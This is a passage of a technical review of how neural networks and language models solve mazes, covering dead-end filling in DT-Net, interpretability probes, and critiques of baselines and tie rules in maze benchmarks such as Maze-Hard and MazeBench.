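Raising the percolation in training from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Although 0.01 is a small value, the formula above implies that about 15% of the training mazes then had a loop. Part of the improvement was to be expected, because most of the test mazes had loops and the new training mazes were more like them.

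Despite this improvement, DT-Net and IT-Net became worse at solving mazes larger than their training mazes as training percolation rose. Their wrong answers also became less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't match them to any known algorithm. They suggest that DT-Net may have switched to imitating a different kind of algorithm, one that can handle loops, but only approximately.

One possible reason for the drop in performance is that loops require the network to compare the lengths of routes, and a maze of 5×5 cells offers only short routes to practise on. In a maze with no loops, the network can decide whether a square belongs to the path without measuring distance. The experiments don't test this explanation.

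The networks trained without loops also differed from one another. IT-Net solved more mazes with loops than DT-Net did. In one example, IT-Net returned a shortest path different from the stored one. In another, it returned a legal path of length 11 when the shortest had length 8. Dead-end filling can't produce either answer. Several rules work equally well on mazes without loops, so the generator alone doesn't determine which one a network will learn.

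### Looking at the intermediate steps

A final output doesn't show how a procedure produced it. A tester can learn more from networks like DT-Net by stopping them at any iteration and reading the unfinished answer.

A model's unfinished answers can distinguish one procedure from another, even on perfect mazes. On the original small maze, one round of dead-end filling removes G, I and K and leaves the rest, including the whole solution path. A search that spreads out from the start has reached only E after one step. Accuracy at different depths can't distinguish these two procedures. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, found that networks with 8 to 44 layers generally solved more mazes as they got deeper and fewer as the mazes got larger. Both procedures would produce that pattern, since both need more steps on larger mazes.

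*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, describes such a test. Its author trained a copy of Bansal and colleagues' network on 9×9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on one 33×33 maze. The network seemed to mark dead ends as off the path and spread this mark along the corridors, stopping at each junction until all branches but one had been decided. The author recognised this as dead-end filling only afterwards. The plots are useful evidence because they show the order of the steps, but they cover only one maze and were read by eye.

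*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also describes a recurrent network that fills dead ends by discarding, at each step, every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and goal. Knutson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and others as some evidence that DT-Net's intermediate steps match those of dead-end filling, which is a stronger kind of agreement than matching final answers.

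However, an experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the network does more than close cells. They ran it on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the first maze, which was still its input. A program that only closes cells couldn't do this, because it would never reopen a cell that was closed in the other maze.

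A slightly different procedure records, for each side of every opening, whether the start or goal lies beyond it, and recomputes every record at each step from the neighbouring ones. In a perfect maze, it reaches the correct records from any initial state, because the records at dead ends are right after one step and correct values spread from there. In a maze with loops, marked records around a loop are recomputed from one another, so a loop that is marked initially stays marked. The final answers are then the same as those of dead-end filling, but the procedure is more like a search because it tracks what lies beyond each opening. No published test shows whether DT-Net works this way.

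Whether a network's internal state settles is an imperfect guide to how well it solves mazes. Bansal and colleagues describe their networks as converging to a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged, and consider this desirable in an algorithm. Knutson and colleagues examined DT-Net's states after 3,000 iterations on 100 mazes of each size. On mazes from 19×19 to 59×59, it never settled on a single state. It alternated between two states in at least 88 of the 100 mazes at each size, yet gave the right answer every time. PI-Net always settled on one state but solved fewer of the large mazes.

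*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) shows how much a model's initial state can matter. Its model, whose steps are known exactly, learns to assign a number, called an energy, to every way of marking the squares of a maze. To solve a 30×30 maze with a unique path, it starts with every open square marked and repeatedly switches a random square to whichever value has the lower energy. From this start, each move removes one dead end, so the model carries out dead-end filling. It had learned which square to remove next but not how to recognise a finished solution, since an empty board had a lower energy than the solution in every maze used for development.

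### A learned algorithm or a shortcut?

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether DT-Net learned an algorithm or a shortcut because they can define its task differently. Bansal and colleagues describe the task as finding the optimal path through a maze. Dead-end filling finds that path in every training maze but fails on valid mazes with loops, so it is a shortcut by the definition used here. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may cause such failures, and that these networks perhaps learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

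The opposing view is that the training mazes required nothing more. In a maze without loops, any path that doesn't double back is the shortest, so the network can learn to match the labels without comparing routes. For such mazes, dead-end filling is a correct and understandable algorithm that works at any size. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* takes roughly this position. It describes the network as technically a learned optimizer, because the network can connect any two points, but one with a very narrow range of goals.

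This disagreement is about whether loops belong to the task, so the failures on loops can't settle it. The failures on other starts are better evidence, because a perfect maze that starts in the middle of a corridor belongs to the task on either view. Dead-end filling solves such a maze, but DT-Net often doesn't. Even on the generous view, then, the network has learned the algorithm only for the kind of start it trained on. The evidence supports only the claim that DT-Net's answers nearly always match those of dead-end filling when the start is a dead end.

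### Maps of the maze inside transformers

Other researchers have looked for a representation of the maze inside transformers that receive it as text. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) uses linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each layer, it trains four probes per cell, one for each side, to predict whether that side is open. All the probes use the activity at a single position in the text. The clearest results came from the second layer of the best model, at the marker for the start of the path. There, the probes could reconstruct much of the maze before the model had written any of its answer.

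A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers can change the internal map and see whether the answer changes. Early attempts to do this with the directions found by linear probes had little success. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) suggests this was because changing the activity in one of those directions also affected a separate feature related to the semicolons in the maze text. The paper instead uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the activity after the first layer with a version rebuilt from these features left the model's behaviour unchanged, so the features seem to capture what the model needs. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* summarises this research and also mentions "adjacency heads", parts of the attention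 mechanism that track which cells connect.

A decoded map is not evidence of search, even if the model uses it. The input text already lists every opening, so the map contains the same information in a more convenient form. Wall following, dead-end filling and breadth-first search all need to know which neighbours are open. Finding the map rules out a model that ignores the walls, but it doesn't show how the model chooses a path.

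Changing the model's internal map could help show whether the model searches, if different rules would give different answers after the change. In the small maze, a researcher could open the wall between K and L in the map without changing the text. A model that searches for the shortest path should switch to A, E, F, J, K, L, while one that follows the left-hand wall should keep its original answer. Moving toward the goal would also produce the new path, so the researcher would need other changes to exclude that rule. The analysis of graph-search transformers by Saparov and colleagues is stronger evidence of search than any map, because it traced how the model combines sets of reachable vertices to produce its answer.

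## Read published maze scores with the generator in view

To interpret a published maze score, a reader needs to know how the generator makes the mazes, where it puts the start and goal, which answers count as correct, and what a simple rule would score. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often leave out the simple rule's score, but a reader can sometimes work it out.

### Maze-Hard and its stored paths

Maze-Hard is a common benchmark for recurrent reasoning models, small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to improve an internal state. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced it along with HRM, a 27-million-parameter model. The benchmark has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each 30×30 squares, and a model must mark a shortest path through each maze.

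The mazes come from the random-wall generator of Lehnert and colleagues, filtered to keep only those whose shortest path is longer than 110. Without walls, no two squares on this grid are more than 58 moves apart. Every solution therefore has a detour ratio of at least 1.9 and includes at least 26 moves that lead away from the goal, so moving toward the goal should nearly always fail. Dead-end filling should fail too, because the mazes have loops.

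Maze-Hard is therefore harder to solve with the usual simple rules than most maze tests, but scoring usually accepts only the stored path. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a maze in this benchmark can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths.

| Method | Exact match on Maze-Hard |
|---|---|
| HRM | 74.5% |
| TRM, which uses one small network instead of HRM's two | 85.3% |
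| PTRM, which adds noise to TRM and selects among several attempts | 86.73% |
| Breadth-first search with a fitted tie rule | 100.0% |

The last row comes from *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026). Their planner runs breadth-first search as a wave of activity from the goal, then traces a path from the start by always moving to the neighbour that the wave reached earliest. They used the training mazes only to choose which end the wave starts from and which direction to prefer in a tie. The best order was down, left, right, up. In an open 3×3 room with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, this order picks the path down, down, right, right out of six shortest paths.

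He and Wu built in the search, which they describe as breadth-first search, so the 100% score isn't evidence that a machine learned to search. The score does show that all 1,000 stored test paths follow one tie rule. There are only 48 combinations of end and order to try, so anyone can recover the rule from the training set.

HRM's score of 74.5% is therefore a lower limit on how often it finds a shortest path, and to score that high it must have learned the tie rule as well as how to find short paths. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* also reports 0% for language models that reason in text. If the same exact match applied to them, a language model that always found a shortest path could still have scored close to zero.

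The tie rule also complicates training. Rotating or mirroring mazes is a common way to get more training data, but the stored path in a rotated maze no longer breaks ties in the order down, left, right, up. A model trained on both original and rotated mazes gets contradictory answers to the same kind of tie.

He and Wu also tested a local rule that doesn't spread a wave from the goal. They recorded which patterns of walls and path squares never occur in a 3×3 window of the training solutions. For example, a path never enters a wall, and every square on it except the two ends has exactly two neighbours on the path. They then let a network adjust its marks until no forbidden pattern remained. The method produced a valid path in 0.0% of the test mazes. This rules out one way of solving Maze-Hard by local patterns, but He and Wu don't report scores for moving toward the goal, dead-end filling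 or a limited look-ahead.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, copy other models' scores from the original papers and note that each score follows its own evaluation protocol. For instance, Spitznagel and Keuper's 94.18% counts shortest paths, so it can't be ranked against TRM's 85.3%.

### Removing the ties brings back dead-end filling

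In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) avoided ties with a new dataset, Maze-Unique, in which every maze has exactly one shortest path. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* describes the dataset as perfect mazes with paths of 100 to 140 cells.

| Method | Exact match on Maze-Unique |
|---|---|
| Networks with 4, 16 or 64 separate layers | 0.0% |
| HRM | 0.3% |
| TRM | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, the paper's own model | 93.0% |

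HRM and TRM did much worse here than on Maze-Hard. They should have done better if ties had been the main difficulty on Maze-Hard, though the different mazes or the training settings could have caused the drop.

The table leaves out dead-end filling, which needs no training and would score 100% on these perfect mazes, higher than the best model. The small energy model described earlier, which carries out dead-end filling, needs very little data on Maze-Unique. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* reports choosing its training settings so that every run solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes, even when trained on only 10.

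Huang and colleagues take ordinary networks' scores of zero as evidence that repeating the same layers is critical for generalisation. That may be right, but dead-end filling also repeats one local step many times, so the comparison doesn't show that the successful models compare routes.

A better dataset would combine the strengths of the two benchmarks. A maze can have loops and still have only one shortest path, so a program could add loops to a maze and discard it if two routes tie for shortest. Exact matching would then be fair, and dead-end filling would fail.

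### What HRM does with its repeated steps

HRM runs in up to 16 segments, each of which updates its internal state and produces a complete answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM nearly always reaches the solution in a very early segment on Maze-Hard. But on hard Sudoku puzzles, its error often stays flat for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero, which they interpret as guessing.

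An early answer rules out a search that advances one square per segment, because that would need more than 100 segments. HRM could still be searching faster than that. Each segment runs its two transformer modules, one of them several times, and by the formula of Ye and colleagues, five layers could in principle connect squares 243 steps apart.

Ren and Liu's Sudoku results suggest another test for mazes. HRM, trained only on extremely hard puzzles, sometimes failed when only one cell was blank. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this. Maze-Hard contains only long paths, so a model trained on it might also fail when the goal is a few moves away. Moving the goal closer in the test mazes would show whether it does.

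*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) also found that the released HRM's solutions on Maze-Hard mostly settle after the first update. HRM keeps a fast-changing low-level state and a slow-changing high-level one. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, and doing the same to the low-level state lowered it by 8.5. The share of correct squares barely changed in either case, so it is a poor measure of whether a path is valid.

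Replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onward. Replacing the high-level state in the same way had little effect until the last step. HRM therefore seems to hold the route mainly in the low-level state while it is working.

Linear probes on HRM's activity were about 90% accurate at predicting facts such as whether the start and goal are connected. But removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones, so the probes don't show how HRM finds the path.

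HRM's errors could be more informative. It misses about 255 of the 1,000 test mazes, and each answer marked wrong could be another shortest path, a longer legal route or a broken path. Many longer legal routes would suggest that HRM connects the start to the goal without reliably comparing path lengths.

### MazeBench: explicit search with limited sight

MazeBench, from Rodríguez Salgado, gives commercial models images of mazes with up to 55% walls. The start and goal are on opposite edges, and the distance between them is at least a third of the grid's height plus width. The models can't use code or other tools. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort did best, solving 96 of the 100 core mazes.

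This is much better evidence of search than a score from a small trained network, because the search described earlier can be read directly in the visible reasoning of some models, such as Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-5.5's method is less certain because it has to be inferred from its token use and the effect of reasoning effort. Without reasoning, it solved only 15 mazes, eight of them nearly empty grids with a straight path to the goal.

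Telling models to avoid grids and search had little effect on this. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with the instruction and 19 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a grid anyway.

Many failures come from misreading the image. At the same reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the core mazes from images and 90 from correct text grids. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6 to 80, but it used reasoning only with the text grids.

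#### Always answering "unreachable"

The benchmark has no baseline that ignores the image. In 28 of the 100 core mazes, the goal can't be reached, and correctly reporting this counts as a solution. A program that always answered "unreachable" would score 28%, beating 11 of the listed model configurations. Opus 4.7 scored 31% from images, only three points higher. A program that always answered "reachable" would be right about reachability 72% of the time, which is close to what many weaker models achieve.

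This baseline matters even more on the ten very hard mazes, which have 20×20 cells. GPT-5.5 solved four, but three of those were unreachable, so always answering "unreachable" would have scored three. The seven reachable mazes turned out as follows:

- one solved
- one wrongly reported as unreachable
- two cut off at the limit of 8,192 output tokens
- three with the right path length but a path that the scorer rejected

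The last three may not all be real failures, because the scorer's list stops at 50 paths per maze. Replaying the moves would show whether the rejected paths were legal. The 50-path limit could also explain some of GPT-5.5's four failures on the core set. All four were in the groups that vary grid size and wall density, which include quite open grids. The model solved all 16 mazes in the group that combines large grids, dense walls and traps.

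The score on the hardest mazes could therefore be well above 4 out of 10 with the full list of paths and a higher token limit. The tests also date from March and April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Another benchmark, *MindTopo* (2026), now uses 6×6 mazes from its former hard tier as its easy level and has added mazes of up to 24×24, perhaps because the old tier had become too easy for newer models.

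### *Lost in Aggregation*: compare the model with a coin

*Lost in Aggregation* tests GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,050 perfect mazes from 3×3 to 30×30 cells. The set mixes backtracker and Prim mazes, with the start and goal in opposite corners. An answer counts if it reaches the goal by legal moves. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three, fell from 96% on 3×3 mazes to 6% on 10×10 mazes. In a brief test, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 40% at 7×7 and 7% at 10×10.

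The paper also tests the models on separate questions about the same mazes, such as which way the path is heading or which branch at a junction leads to the goal. The models still answered many of these correctly on large mazes. The paper concludes that they have the individual skills but can't combine them over a long route.

The baseline for the heading questions is 25%, for guessing among four options, which is too low when the start and goal are always in opposite corners. If a question asks for the first move, a corner has only two possible exits, so a guess between them is right at least half the time. If it asks for the general direction of the goal, always giving the same answer would often be right.

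The argument about combining skills has a similar weakness. At 10×10, the models chose the right branch in 48% of the separate questions. Even with no other problem, a model with that accuracy would get through an average of 5.5 junctions only about 2% of the time, which matches the observed success rate. The paper argues that there must be a further problem, because the models chose correctly at only 30% of the junctions they visited while navigating, and the gap grew with maze size.

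But one wrong turn can produce this gap. Inside a false branch, a solver can reach the goal only by turning back, so if it keeps going forward, it is wrong at every later junction. Larger mazes have larger false branches, and the models almost never turned back successfully. A fairer comparison would count only the junctions up to and including the first wrong turn.

#### When a program does the walking

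In a further experiment, a program walked along the corridors, returned from dead ends and asked the model only which branch to take. The model also received a list of its earlier choices and the dead ends found so far. GPT-4o's success rate on 7×7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. The paper concludes that language models are best used for choosing branches at junctions.

The missing baseline is a coin. Suppose the same program picked a random untried branch at each junction and went back when none was left. In a perfect maze this always reaches the goal, if the test allows enough choices. Its average number of steps is also easy to calculate. It explores each false branch on the way with probability 1/2, and doing so means crossing every opening in that branch twice. In a maze with N cells and a solution of L moves, the average is therefore at most

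L + ½ × 2 × (N − 1 − L) = N − 1

moves between cells. The paper's coordinates give walls and openings their own squares, so each such move takes two steps.

| Maze | GPT-4o's success with the walking program | GPT-4o's steps | Average steps with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 94% | 79 | at most 96 |
| 10×10 | 80% | 234 | at most 198 |
| 15×15 | 70% | 650 | at most 448 |

GPT-4o may have done slightly better than chance on the smallest of these mazes, but on the larger two it took more steps than random choices would need. If the paper counts moves between cells instead, the figures in the last column are half as large and GPT-4o looks even worse. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the program's ability to back out of dead ends. Showing that GPT-4o's choices helped would require comparing them with random ones under the same limit on choices.

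### Video models that end in the right place

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, test whether video models can solve mazes by generating a video of a ball moving to the goal. Their benchmark, VR-Bench, has five types of task: regular mazes, mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, open fields with traps, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The paper describes the maze generator only as custom code and gives no rule for placing the start and goal, so a reader can't tell which regularities the types share.

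They fine-tuned a video model separately on each type and tested it on the others. They describe the gains on other types as transferable reasoning, but the results differ greatly between the two main metrics. "Exact match" requires the ball to follow the stored shortest path, while "success" requires only that it end in the goal area.

| Training type | Test type | Exact match | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
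| Regular mazes | Regular mazes | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Trap fields | Regular mazes | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| Regular mazes | Trap fields | 1.4% | 88.9% |
| Curved mazes | 3D mazes | 0.0% | 79.2% |

The model trained on trap fields reached the goal area in regular mazes more often than the model trained on regular mazes, but it never followed the whole correct path. On average, it made its first mistake after only 10.9% of the path. The success metric doesn't check for walls, and Wan and colleagues saw balls break through walls or disappear and reappear elsewhere.

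The baseline to add is a ball that moves straight to the goal and ignores the walls. It would score 100% for success on every type of maze. The high success rates across types therefore show that the models learned to bring the ball to the goal marker, but they aren't evidence of maze solving. Exact match across types never exceeded 5.6%.

Exact match can also be too strict. On trap fields, the model trained on them always reached the goal, and its routes were 3.9% longer than the shortest, but it matched the stored path only 38.9% of the time. Open fields have many shortest paths, so some of the rejected routes may have been correct. A legal-path score, which checks every move against the walls, would be more informative than either metric.

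*Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) does check every move. Its 50 test mazes come from recursive division, with 10 of each size from 6×6 to 10×10. But the start is always in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner, so a trained model can ignore the goal marker. The far-corner results of Newman and colleagues show how much placement can affect a video model's score. With only 50 mazes, chance can shift a score near 50% by about 14 points either way.

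The paper's second metric, progress, is the length of the longest sequence of cells that the model's route and the stored path share in the same order, divided by the length of the stored path. Extra cells in between don't lower the score. On the small maze with cells A to L, the right-hand wall follower visits every false branch and still scores 100% on progress, because the cells of the stored path (A, E, F, B, C, D, H, L) all appear in order along its route. Readers therefore need to consider a high progress score together with the length of the route.
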